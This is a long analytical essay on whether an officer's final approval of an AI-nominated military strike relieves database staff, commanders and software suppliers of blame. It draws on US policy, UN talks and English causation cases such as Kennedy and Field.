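# Does a final human approval absorb the blame for an AI-assisted strike?

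## What a final approval is, and what it would mean for it to absorb blame

Armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions about strikes. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, reports that militaries now use it in choosing targets, deciding how much force to apply and weighing the likely harm to civilians. Much of this software consists of decision-support systems, which gather intelligence and propose or rank targets but leave a person to authorise the strike. One example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which runs Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine, Maven helped generate and prioritise targets in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran.

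The *approver* is the person whose authorisation is the last human decision before a strike. An *upstream contributor* is anyone whose earlier act or omission helped to bring the strike about, such as an analyst, the commander who set up the process, or the software supplier. When a strike kills the wrong people, the approver is the obvious person to blame. An old idea in law and moral philosophy goes further, holding that when a later person acts freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts, that act breaks the link between the earlier contributors and the harm, so they escape blame for it. It is an open question whether a soldier's approval can do that when most of what the soldier knows about the target comes from a machine.

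### From the record to the launch

Suppose an intelligence database lists a house on the edge of a town as a militia's command post. An analyst made the entry years ago, when it was correct. The militia has since left and a family has moved in. The database staff were responsible for reviewing old entries, but nobody reviewed this one.

When fighting starts, a decision-support system combines the entry with other data, perhaps imagery or intercepted signals, and places the building on a ranked list. A *nomination* is the proposed target together with the evidence the system displays for it. People chose the data sources, the ranking method and the threshold for getting on the list, but nobody picked this particular building at this step.

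Humans then review the nomination. Analysts may compare it with other intelligence, and planners choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians the strike would harm. According to War on the Rocks, British doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether the force could lawfully strike the target and a policy adviser consider whether it should. The approver, a commander or an officer acting under a commander's delegated authority, then approves the nomination, rejects it or sends it back for more work. After approval, a crew receives the order, loads the coordinates and fires. Armed forces differ in the details, and a strike planned over weeks gets more review than one on a target that appeared ten minutes ago.

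The approver has the final authority over the strike, but the crew acts afterward. If the last person to act always took all the blame, it would fall on whoever pressed the launch key, and few people would accept that if the crew had no reason to doubt its coordinates. An argument that the approval relieves people involved earlier of blame must therefore rest on something other than when it was given, such as what the approver knew or had the power to refuse.

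The pace of strikes does not show how long an approver spent on each target. War on the Rocks takes a widely cited figure for the Iran war, a thousand strikes in twenty-four hours, and calculates that it leaves about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That holds only if the decisions were made one at a time. Twenty officers working in parallel would have nearly half an hour for each decision, and staff may have prepared many of the targets before the war began. The same article also describes a "triage trap", in which the software determines which options a commander sees. More time with a nomination would not fix this, because the approver cannot weigh a target or a doubt that never appears on the screen.

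### What the US rules require

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets an operator has selected. Its software may find potential targets, alert the operator to them and prioritize selected targets, as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select.

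Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. Anyone who authorises the use of these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The directive also calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. Unlike semi-autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with some exceptions.

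These requirements probably do not apply to decision-support systems. The directive does not mention such software by name, and it excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A program that ranks buildings for an officer and has no connection to a launcher appears to fit that exclusion. However, the directive lists cueing targets to an operator as a semi-autonomous function, so a program that feeds a weapon directly might count as part of the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. It adds that this would require an updated definition, which supports reading the 2023 text as excluding such software. If that reading is right, the requirement for auditable data sources, which might have exposed the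 outdated entry for the house, does not apply to the system that nominated it as a target.

An update to the 2023 directive may settle the matter. In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The memorandum's accountability clause covers free speech, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, but not who should answer for a mistaken strike.

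Even where the directive plainly applies, its central phrase is vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the original version nor the 2023 revision makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is, or who decides. The Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI cover a wider range of tools, but they come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day." The GAO surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. Four officials reported requirements that did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The ten projects were a small sample of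 more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

The law of war binds the officer in any case, and it requires feasible precautions to verify that a target is military. Neither the directive nor the memo specifies how much someone must know about a nomination before approving it.

### Cause, blame and liability

Under the legal rule on intervening acts (*novus actus interveniens*), a person's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the causal link between someone else's earlier conduct and the harm.

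That is a rule about causation, which courts use in deciding liability, and blame is a separate question. After a strike on the house, people will ask who was responsible, which can mean three things. They may want to know who *caused* the deaths, meaning whose acts or omissions helped bring them about. They may want to know who is *blameworthy*, meaning who deserves moral blame, or who is *liable*, meaning whom a court can punish or order to pay compensation.

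Whether someone caused a death, deserves blame for it, or is legally liable for it are separate questions. The analyst who first entered the house in the database helped to cause the deaths, since without the entry there would have been no nomination, but he described the building correctly and deserves no blame. An employer can owe damages for an employee's negligence without having done anything wrong, so liability does not require blame. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, so an officer who kills a family through laziness may deserve a great deal of blame and still not be guilty of that crime.

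A person can be to blame without causing harm. A gunman who shoots at someone and misses is still to blame for shooting. So even if the officer's approval breaks the causal link between the neglected database and the deaths, the database staff may still be to blame. A defender of the old idea can accept this and hold that the staff are to blame for neglecting their records, but that only the approver is to blame *for the deaths*. This position is more plausible than the claim that the staff did nothing wrong, and it is the one worth testing.

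### Responsibility and relief

To *absorb* the blame for a harm is to take on all of it, so that upstream contributors have none. An approver can therefore be responsible for a strike without absorbing the blame, because upstream contributors may also be to blame.

Holding one person responsible does not by itself clear the others of blame. If a technician mislabels a scan, and a surgeon then skips the standard check and removes the wrong kidney, the surgeon is to blame, but it would take a further argument to show that the technician is not. People easily assume otherwise, perhaps because in ordinary talk "she is responsible" often means "so leave the others alone".

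Official wording usually supports only the claim that the approving officer is responsible. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would require systems that let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. An officer can have ultimate responsibility while the database staff have some too. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, reproduced in its Directive 3000.09, are if anything evidence against the idea that approval absorbs blame. Under them, personnel remain "responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities", which includes the people who built and fielded a system as well as the officer who used it.

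An approval also absorbs no blame from upstream contributors who were blameless from the start, such as the analyst who made the original entry. We can test whether an approval has absorbed blame by imagining the strike without it, with the same neglected entry going to a weapon that fires without human authorisation. If the database staff would then deserve blame for the deaths, and the officer's approval reduces that blame to nothing, the approval has absorbed it. The comparison is imperfect, since staff who know that no human will check their work have a reason to be more careful, but it distinguishes people whose blame was absorbed from people who had none.

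### One house, three approvals

The nomination of the house reaches an officer, who approves it within two minutes. A missile hits the building and kills the family. What the officer knew, or could have found out, can vary while the rest of the story stays fixed:

- In *Knowing*, the officer knows that the building is a family house and approves the strike anyway.
- In *Misled*, the officer believes that it is a command post, and no available check would have shown otherwise.
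- In *Careless*, the officer believes that it is a command post. A ten-minute check, such as opening a recent satellite image, would have shown a family house, and the officer did not make it.

The upstream contributors behave identically in all three versions. The same entry goes unreviewed, and the same software gives it the same rank. So if the database staff are to blame for the deaths in Misled but not in Knowing, only the officer's knowledge explains the difference. A believer in absorption has to accept that result. But many of us already accept something similar about drunk drivers. If two of them drive equally badly and only one hits a child, we blame that driver more, though luck made the difference. So even if the result seems strange, as it will to some people, that alone is not enough reason to reject absorption.

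Knowing is closest to the kind of act the legal rule describes, because the officer has the decisive fact and acts on it. In Misled, the officer lacks that fact and has no way to get it. Careless is harder to place, because the officer lacks the fact but could have learned it. I would guess that this is also the more likely failure for any officer working through a long list of nominations.

 The example leaves open how strongly the pace of the work discouraged a ten-minute check.

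### The Lantos Commission hearing

Members of Congress considered what a final approval is worth on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists decision-support systems among the technologies under discussion and mentions concern about the erosion of meaningful human control. In February, a missile that was probably American had struck a school in Minab, Iran, and House Democrats had since asked the Pentagon whether AI helped identify the target.

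"The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission in testimony reported by Military Times. She said that in many scenarios, the human who makes the final decision may not have enough information or time, or the ability to challenge the system's recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that a faster kill chain makes it difficult to establish whether meaningful human discernment took place before a strike.

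The commission opened with a case from 2004 in which it plainly had. Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison could see the men for himself, while the officer who approves the strike on the house has only the nomination and whatever checks there is time to make.

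Mysyshyn's remark is about control, and it is expert opinion rather than a study of real approvals. It still matters for blame, because an officer who could not have known better, or could not have refused, has a strong excuse. But excusing the officer does not by itself shift the blame to anyone else.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer and a scholar of military ethics, said that small changes in the input of a statistical AI system can produce substantially different outputs, and that with complex systems it can be hard to reconstruct afterwards how a recommendation came about. An investigator of a real strike who cannot reconstruct the nomination may be unable to tell Misled from Careless.

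Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, cautioned against treating AI as the source of every problem. If commanders have already decided that a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, he said, the machine operates within a framework that humans defined. Like the staff who forgot to review a database entry, these commanders contributed to the strike before any nomination reached the approver, but they made a deliberate choice about civilian deaths.

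## The legal rule: when a later person's act breaks the chain of causation

In *Causation in the Law* (1959, second edition 1985), the Oxford legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the fullest defence of the idea that a later person's choice can relieve earlier contributors of responsibility. English judges have used their wording since, in cases about heroin, whisky, acid and gunfire. None of these cases concerns an air strike, and a military court or international tribunal judging one would apply its own rules. But lawyers have tested the idea most rigorously in these cases, some of which involved people who relied on others for their information.

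### Hart and Honoré's account

Every event has more necessary conditions than anyone could list. A house fire needs oxygen as well as a dropped match, but an investigator would name only the match as the cause. Hart and Honoré argued that the conditions people single out as causes are either departures from the normal course of events or voluntary human acts. When people trace a harm back to its cause, they usually go no further than a voluntary act intended to cause it.

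Suppose a man throws a lighted cigarette into the bracken at the edge of a forest. If an ordinary breeze fans the flames and the forest burns, he caused the fire, although it would not have happened without the breeze. Now suppose the flames are dying when a stranger pours petrol on them to burn the forest down. In Hart and Honoré's view, the stranger caused the fire and the smoker did not. The stranger differs from the breeze because he chose the result, although both came after the cigarette and both were necessary for the fire.

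Hart and Honoré called an act voluntary if it was free, deliberate and informed. They worked from the excuses that people ordinarily accept and did not require a choice that nothing had influenced, which would have drawn them into the dispute about free will. An act is less than fully voluntary if the person was physically forced, too young or too mentally disordered to understand, under threat, escaping a danger, doing a legal or moral duty, or unaware of a fact that mattered. In these cases, the search for a cause can continue past the act to whoever made the threat, created the danger or caused the mistake.

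They also allowed that people can be answerable for harm when they give others the opportunity to do it. If a lodger promises to lock the front door but forgets, and a thief takes the silver, the owner can reasonably hold the lodger answerable for the loss, because the promise was meant to keep thieves out. The database staff who failed to review the entry for the house resemble the lodger in one respect, because their task also existed to prevent a particular kind of harm. Whether that kind of harm included an officer's approval depends on what the officer knew.

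Hart and Honoré defended the rule on two grounds. One was that it reflected ordinary judgement, since judges mostly used the same notion of cause as everyone else, and that notion had a structure worth describing. They were answering the many American legal scholars of the time who thought judges were making policy decisions when they spoke of "proximate cause". Hart and Honoré's answer is partly a claim about how people think, and psychologists have since tested it.

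Their other ground, stated most directly in the preface to the second edition, was moral. People come to see themselves as separate persons largely through the changes they make in the world by their own acts. If responsibility for every act ran back without limit to parents, teachers, employers and suppliers, nobody could call an outcome their own. This argument explains well why a person should answer for what he freely does, but it is less useful for deciding whether someone else should answer for it too.

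### The syringe in Kennedy

The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, gave the leading modern statement of the rule in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Marco Bosque had asked Simon Kennedy for "a bit to make him sleep", according to evidence quoted in the case note *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008). Kennedy warned him to take care not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to him. Bosque injected himself, gave the syringe back and soon stopped breathing. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the House of Lords quashed the conviction.

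For the type of manslaughter it alleged, the prosecution had to prove that Kennedy had committed a crime that caused the death. The prosecution relied on the Offences against the Person Act 1861, which makes it an offence to administer a noxious substance to someone, to cause another person to administer it, or to cause the victim to take it. Kennedy had not administered the heroin, because Bosque injected himself. To show that Kennedy had caused Bosque to take it, the prosecution would have had to treat Bosque's decision as an effect of Kennedy's conduct.

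Lord Bingham, giving the court's reasons, refused to do that. He wrote that the criminal law generally assumes free will and treats informed adults of sound mind as able to decide for themselves how to act. He borrowed a comparison from the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, that urging someone to act does not cause them to act in the way that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil. He listed exceptions for the young, the vulnerable and people not fully responsible for their actions, and for duress, necessity, deception and mistake, but nobody had argued that any applied to Bosque. The appeal court had asked when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely takes the drug and dies. Lord Bingham answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never."

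The ruling drew criticism from people who accepted its result. Some doubted that a heroin user's choice is free, a point the House of Lords did not have to decide. Cherkassky, in *Kennedy and Unlawful Act Manslaughter* (2008), objected that the judges ignored foreseeability. She compared *R v Rafferty* (2007), in which three young men attacked a seventeen-year-old on a beach. Rafferty elbowed the victim in the back, took his debit card and left to withdraw cash. While he was away, the other two dragged the boy into the sea and drowned him. The Court of Appeal held that a jury could properly treat the drowning only as a new intervening act. In Cherkassky's reading, the decisive fact was that Rafferty had not expected the drowning, whereas Kennedy could hardly have expected Bosque to do anything with the syringe except inject himself.

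The two cases can be reconciled. Under *Kennedy*, a fully voluntary act breaks the chain whether or not anyone could have predicted it, and foreseeability matters only when the later act is less than voluntary. If an officer approves ninety-nine nominations in a hundred, the people who supply them can count on approval almost as safely as Kennedy could count on the injection. But that alone would not keep them in the causal chain, unless the officer's approval also fails one of the conditions.

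### Free

In *R v Pagett* (1983), David Pagett held a pregnant sixteen-year-old, Gail Kinchen, in front of him as a shield and fired a shotgun at police officers in the dark. They fired back and killed her. Pagett argued that the officers had caused her death, but the Court of Appeal, drawing on Hart and Honoré, upheld his conviction for manslaughter. Lord Justice Robert Goff reasoned that a reasonable act of self-preservation provoked by the accused does not break the chain of causation, and that the same holds for a police officer's reasonable act in the course of duty. An intervening act relieves the accused only if it was, in words that Cherkassky quotes, "so independent of the act of the accused" that the law should regard it as the cause of death.

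Courts treat a victim's attempt to escape similarly. In *R v Roberts* (1971), a woman jumped from a moving car to get away from a man who was molesting her. The court held him responsible for her injuries because her reaction was foreseeable. The police and the passenger did have a choice in a limited sense, since the police could have held their fire and she could have stayed in the car. But the attackers had left them only bad options, and the courts held the attackers responsible for the results.

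*R v Wallace* (2018) took this reasoning further. Berlinah Wallace threw sulphuric acid over her former partner, Mark van Dongen. *Voluntary euthanasia individual autonomy and the chain of causation*, from the London barristers' chambers 6KBW, recounts that he lost his left leg and the sight in one eye, and was paralysed from the neck down. More than a year later, doctors in Belgium ended his life by lethal injection at his request, after satisfying themselves, as Belgian law required, that he was choosing freely.

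The trial judge ruled that this could not be murder. The Court of Appeal disagreed and sent the question to a jury, reasoning that a decision arising directly from the injuries was not the free and unfettered choice that the rule requires. *Adam Vaitilingam QC secures conviction in groundbreaking case* (2018), published by the prosecuting barrister's chambers, Albion Chambers, describes the case as the first murder prosecution anywhere to follow a victim's choice of euthanasia. To convict Wallace of murder, the jury had to be sure that the acid attack was a significant and operating cause of death, and that it was foreseeable that her victim might end his life because of his injuries. The second jury acquitted her of murder but convicted her of the acid attack, for which she received a life sentence.

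*Wallace* is a weak precedent for treating every hard choice as unfree. Van Dongen was choosing between death and a life that his attacker had made unbearable to him, and an officer with a list of nominations faces no comparable choice. *Pagett* is closer, since the police there acted out of duty, as soldiers do. But the police had to deal with an armed man who was shooting at them, while the officer had the authority to reject the house or send it back for more work. The courts look for a threat, an emergency or a duty that leaves little room for choice, and the story of the house includes none of these. In another strike, time pressure might leave an officer that little room, but no case described here establishes how much pressure would be enough.

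### Informed

The courts have had most trouble with this condition, all of it over one death. Peter Farquhar, aged sixty-nine, died at home in October 2015 after drinking whisky and taking Dalmane, a prescription sedative. Benjamin Field, who was much younger, had pretended to love him and persuaded him to change his will. At Field's trial in 2019, the jury had to decide whether he had murdered Farquhar, who seemed to have drunk the whisky willingly, knowing what it was. The judge directed the jury that they could find that Field caused the death by giving Farquhar the whisky, unless Farquhar knew that Field meant it to kill him. The jury convicted Field of murder.

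In 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld Field's conviction. The judges reasoned that Farquhar had believed he was drinking with someone who would look after him, so Field's secret purpose changed the nature of what Farquhar was doing. They compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who goes into the water because a false friend has promised to rescue him.

Five years later, in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), a different panel of the Court of Appeal rejected this reasoning. The weak swimmer goes in because of the promise, but there was no evidence that Farquhar thought whisky, which he often drank, put him in any danger, or that any hope of rescue affected his decision. He knew what was in the glass, and in the court's view Field's part in supplying the whisky did not differ in any legally important way from the supply of heroin in *Kennedy*. The court quashed the murder conviction. The judges also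 noted academic criticism that both *Wallace* and the 2021 ruling had widened liability for homicide by weakening the idea of a voluntary act.

Two panels had now disagreed, so the prosecution took the case to the Supreme Court. The court's page on the appeal, *R v Field* (2026), lists among the issues whether the justices should reconsider *Kennedy*. According to LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial*, five justices ruled in December 2026 that the trial judge's directions had been wrong in law and that Field should face a retrial. Lord Leggatt said that the supplier's intention does not affect whether a voluntary decision to drink was also an informed one. "Only acts done in furtherance of intentions have physical consequences," he added. Field's barrister had argued that the prosecution's reasoning would make Field a murderer if he had handed over Farquhar's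 car keys on request, hoping Farquhar would die, and Farquhar had then crashed.

A person can make an informed decision without knowing another's purpose, such as Field's, but he must know the facts that make his act dangerous. The prosecution alleged that Field had slipped Farquhar the sedative Dalmane without his knowledge. If so, the Court of Appeal said, Farquhar did not voluntarily decide to take it, and his decision to drink the whisky was not fully informed, because the hidden drug made the whisky much more dangerous. The jury never had to decide whether this happened.

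The officer in Misled does not know that a family lives in the house. Not knowing this makes the approval uninformed, because it is a fact about the target, as the Dalmane was a fact about the drink. If the officer relied on a false mark on the nomination saying that someone had recently verified the entry, the mark would be more like the promise of rescue. An officer who knows who is in the house can be fully informed without knowing why the supplier built the software or what the commander hoped to achieve with it.

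A defender of absorption could reply that the officer is informed because he knows, in general, that databases go stale. The House of Lords treated Bosque as informed even though he knew only that he was injecting heroin and that heroin can kill, not that this injection would kill him. One answer is that Bosque knew what kind of substance was in the syringe and was uncertain only about its effect on him, whereas the officer is mistaken about what is in the building. Similarly, somebody who accepts a drink at a party knows that people sometimes spike drinks, but that does not make him informed about the sedative in his own glass. The defender would have a much better argument if the nomination read "last checked nine years ago, occupants unknown", since the officer would then be knowingly striking a building whose use nobody had established.

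### Deliberate

Almost every approval is deliberate in the everyday sense, because the officer reads the nomination and means to approve it. For Hart and Honoré, though, a later person's act is deliberate only if he intends the harm that follows, not just the bodily movement. The stranger in the forest might try to put the fire out by carefully pouring from a can that he believes holds water but that actually holds petrol. Because he does not mean to burn the forest, his act does not relieve the man who threw the cigarette of responsibility.

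The officers in Misled and Careless are like the stranger with the wrong can. They mean to destroy a militia's command post but kill a family instead. Although they intend to kill somebody, they do not intend the family's deaths, which are the deaths that need explaining. The officer in Knowing may not want the family dead either, and might be targeting a weapons cache in the garden. But English law allows a jury to find intention where someone foresaw death as a virtually certain result of his act, as the House of Lords settled in *R v Woollin* (1998). Approving a missile strike on a house that the officer knows is occupied would usually meet that test.

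English courts have not always used the narrow sense. Neither Bosque nor Farquhar intended to die, yet the courts treated the injection and the drinking as voluntary acts of the relevant kind. In *Kennedy* this was partly because the statute required the prosecution to show who caused the heroin to be taken, and Bosque did intend to take it. The strike also differs morally, because Bosque risked his own life, which adults have some right to do, whereas the family in the house had no say in the officer's decision. Even if a court accepted the wider sense and counted an intended strike as deliberate, the officer in Misled would still not meet the requirement of being informed.

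### Not acting in concert

*R v Latif* (1996) shows the remaining condition most clearly. Shahzad, a heroin dealer, delivered a consignment in Pakistan to a man he believed would help get it into Britain. The man was an informer, and a British customs officer carried the drugs to England. Shahzad followed, expecting to collect them, and customs officers arrested him. The court had to decide whether he had caused the heroin to enter the country.

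Lord Steyn answered with a version of Hart and Honoré's principle, which Cherkassky quotes. A second person's free, deliberate and informed intervention relieves the first actor if that person "intends to exploit the situation created by the first" and is "not acting in concert with him". The customs officers had pretended to help Shahzad but brought the heroin in for their own purposes, so he had not caused the importation. He was still guilty, because the offence also covered being concerned in an attempt, and the House of Lords upheld his conviction.

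Without the condition about concert, a gang could divide up a murder and everyone except the gunman could use the gunman's free choice as a defence. Criminal lawyers usually look for a shared purpose to commit the crime, which working in the same organisation does not establish. The database staff and the officer in Knowing both serve the same targeting process, but they do not share a plan to kill a family. Suppose, however, that a commander has told approvers to accept strikes on occupied houses when they have no military reason to do so, and the officer in Knowing follows that instruction. The two are then acting together, and the officer's approval does not relieve the commander of responsibility. Steven Feldstein warned the Lantos Commission about a related problem, commanders who have already decided how much civilian harm to accept, but a decision to accept some lawful civilian harm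 is not an agreement to murder anyone.

### Careless and foreseeable later acts

If the officer in Careless did not act voluntarily in Hart and Honoré's sense, the carelessness might still break the chain on some other ground. But criminal courts have mostly held that a negligent act does not break the chain when it follows a deliberate injury. In *R v Smith* (1959), a soldier stabbed another with a bayonet during a barrack-room fight. Comrades dropped the wounded man twice on the way to the medical station, where his treatment was thoroughly bad. The court still treated the stabbing as the cause of death, holding that a second cause relieves the attacker only if it is so overwhelming that the original wound is merely part of the history.

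*R v Cheshire* (1991) is more striking, because the victim's gunshot wounds had almost healed. He died when his windpipe became blocked, a complication of his treatment that the doctors had failed to recognise. The Court of Appeal upheld the gunman's murder conviction. Goff had already explained in *Pagett* that an accused's act need not be the sole or even the main cause of death, as long as it contributed significantly. These cases give only limited guidance on the house, because Smith and Cheshire had attacked their victims. Judges may well be more willing to hold a violent man responsible for what follows than they would be with database staff who attacked nobody.

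A river pollution case is a closer analogy to neglected records. Empress Car Company kept a diesel tank with no lock on its tap in a yard in Wales. One night an unknown person opened the tap and the diesel ran into a river. In *Empress Car* (1998) the House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution, an offence that required neither intention nor negligence. Lord Hoffmann asked whether the stranger's act was an ordinary fact of life or something extraordinary. He considered vandalism ordinary, so the company had caused the pollution even though the vandal acted deliberately.

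Lord Hoffmann also argued that what counts as the cause depends on why someone is asking. If a thief takes a radio from a parked car, a criminal court will say that the thief caused the loss. The owner's wife, who has seen this happen three times in a year, may say that the owner caused it by leaving the radio in the car, and both can be right. This threatens the idea that final approval absorbs the blame, because an inquiry into record-keeping could trace the deaths to the staff while a murder trial traced them to the officer. In *Kennedy*, however, Lord Bingham confined this reasoning to its setting. Cherkassky reports that he regarded strict liability for pollution as a wholly different context from the offence of giving someone a noxious substance.

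### Negligence law

Civil courts deciding claims for compensation are much readier to hold an earlier contributor liable alongside a later one. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), seven boys from a borstal, a prison for young offenders, were camping on an island with three officers. The officers allegedly went to bed and left them unsupervised, and the boys took a yacht and damaged another one. The Home Office argued that it could not be liable for what the boys chose to do. The House of Lords held that it could owe the damaged yacht's owners a duty of care, because the officers had control of the boys and this kind of damage was a very likely result of leaving them alone. Lord Reid said that a mere possibility of later wrongdoing would not be enough. English courts have since been reluctant to make people guard against strangers' crimes unless they have some special responsibility for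 the stranger or the danger.

In American law, a superseding cause is a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. A later person's negligence usually doesn't count as one if it was foreseeable. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of the case law, even a crime may not count if the risk of it was what made the earlier conduct negligent. New York's highest court applied similar reasoning in *Derdiarian v Felix Contracting* (1980). A driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, drove into a street excavation and struck a worker, who was splashed with boiling enamel. The contractor had put up only a flimsy barrier. The driver's negligence did not relieve the contractor of liability, because a careless driver entering the site was the kind of danger a proper barrier should have kept out.

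The staff who had to review the database had a similar task. Old entries hurt people when somebody relies on them without checking, so the review should have ensured that an officer's careless approval did no harm. A family suing over the strike could therefore argue that both the staff and the officer were negligent. The family would struggle to get a hearing because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some negligence claims against the US government, excludes those arising from combat in wartime. The case law is still useful for how it divides responsibility between people.

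Judges in Canada have recently gone further by dropping some of the causal language. *Hemmings v Padmore* (2026) concerned a woman who suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage during a caesarean delivery. Canadian Litigation Counsel's *Hemmings v. Padmore, 2026 SCC 34* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court of Canada separated two steps. A claimant must first show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's negligence, and the court then asks whether the injury was a reasonably foreseeable result of it. Only the anaesthesiologist was liable in the end, although the trial judge had also found the hospital and another practitioner negligent. Plaxton's *The dustbin of history?* (2026) reports that all the justices wanted to stop calling the second step "legal causation". Three of them described it as a normative inquiry into whether the connection is strong enough for liability.

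If they are right, and if the same is true of criminal law, a judge who says that an approval "broke the chain" is announcing a decision about who should answer for the deaths. Someone who wants to clear the database staff would then have to defend that decision with reasons other than the broken chain. Hart and Honoré would disagree, because they think the stranger with the petrol caused the fire in a way that the smoker did not, whatever anyone decides about liability.

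### The three approvals

Of the three versions of the strike on the house, only Knowing meets all the conditions for breaking the chain of causation, and only for upstream contributors who were not acting in concert with the officer. Misled and Careless fail the same two conditions. Careless fails them because courts look at what a person knew, and in none of the cases did a court treat someone as informed merely because he could have found out. A judge who wanted to treat the careless officer as the sole cause would have to call his failure to check extraordinary, which is hard to do if officers often skip such checks.

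Even if the chain of causation is unbroken, a prosecutor would still have to prove that the database staff had a legal duty to review the entry and that their neglect was bad enough to be criminal. A separate doctrine, innocent agency, covers people who use someone else's ignorance to commit a crime, but the staff were not using the officer to do anything. The table applies the conditions to the database staff's neglect and assumes that nobody threatened or compelled the officer.

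| Condition | Knowing | Misled | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Met | Met | Met |
| Deliberate, in Hart and Honoré's sense | Met, if the officer intended the family's deaths or saw them as virtually certain | Not met: the officer meant to hit a command post | Not met: the officer meant to hit a command post |
| Informed | Met | Not met: no available check would have revealed the family | Not met: the officer lacked the fact, although a ten-minute check would have supplied it |
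| Not acting in concert | Met for the database staff; not met for a commander who shared a plan to kill civilians | Met: nobody planned to kill civilians | Met: nobody planned to kill civilians |
| Causal link to the staff's neglect in criminal law | Broken | Not broken | Probably not broken, unless the officer's carelessness was extraordinary |
| Effect of the approval on the staff's liability in negligence | Probably relieves them, since reviewing old entries is no protection against an officer who knows the truth | Does not relieve them | Does not relieve them; the staff and the officer could both be liable |

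## The view that whoever approves the strike answers for it

Officials who defend AI-assisted targeting point to the person who decided and seldom talk about causation. In the spring of 2026, while the strike on the Minab school was still under investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." He added that AI was not making lethal decisions, according to Lyngaas's CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Both remarks are about who decides, but they don't settle who deserves blame for a bad decision, and "humans" could include an analyst or a planner as well as the approver.

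A Pentagon official gave CNN a fuller answer, saying that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with "the human operator and the chain of command" and not within the software. Under this answer, the operator shares responsibility with everyone above them, and only the software has none. The official did not mention the people who maintain the data or sell the program.

### The principle in the UN talks

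Diplomats have made a similar but more careful claim. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, endorsed the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. The treaty's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) then worked the principle into a draft agreement, the *Rolling text* (2025), under which states, parties to a conflict and individuals all remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons throughout the weapons' life cycle. That wording covers an engineer's decision about training data as well as an officer's decision to launch.

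The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair told a meeting the following week that the agreed elements included measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript. In November the treaty's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. It did not authorise negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

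The 2025 draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, so it does not apply to the software that nominated the house. Its reasoning still applies, because a ranking program can no more bear responsibility than a missile can. But that reasoning shows only that responsibility stays with human beings, not which ones. Some participants plainly had several people in mind. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the September session, the British delegate warns against focusing "too narrowly" on responsibility at one point in a weapon's life cycle. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a paragraph calling for oversight by a "responsible chain of command".

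### Military writers

Soldiers and their advisers come closer to naming one person as responsible. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from a US defence department study centre, Filler argues that commanders "retain ultimate responsibility" for authorising the use of AI systems. He worries that officers will use a machine's output to shield themselves from moral responsibility, and he thinks any gap in accountability comes from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices. But he also holds developers responsible for foreseeable design flaws, operators for judging the context, and states for the legal framework. He insists that this division does not reduce anyone's responsibility.

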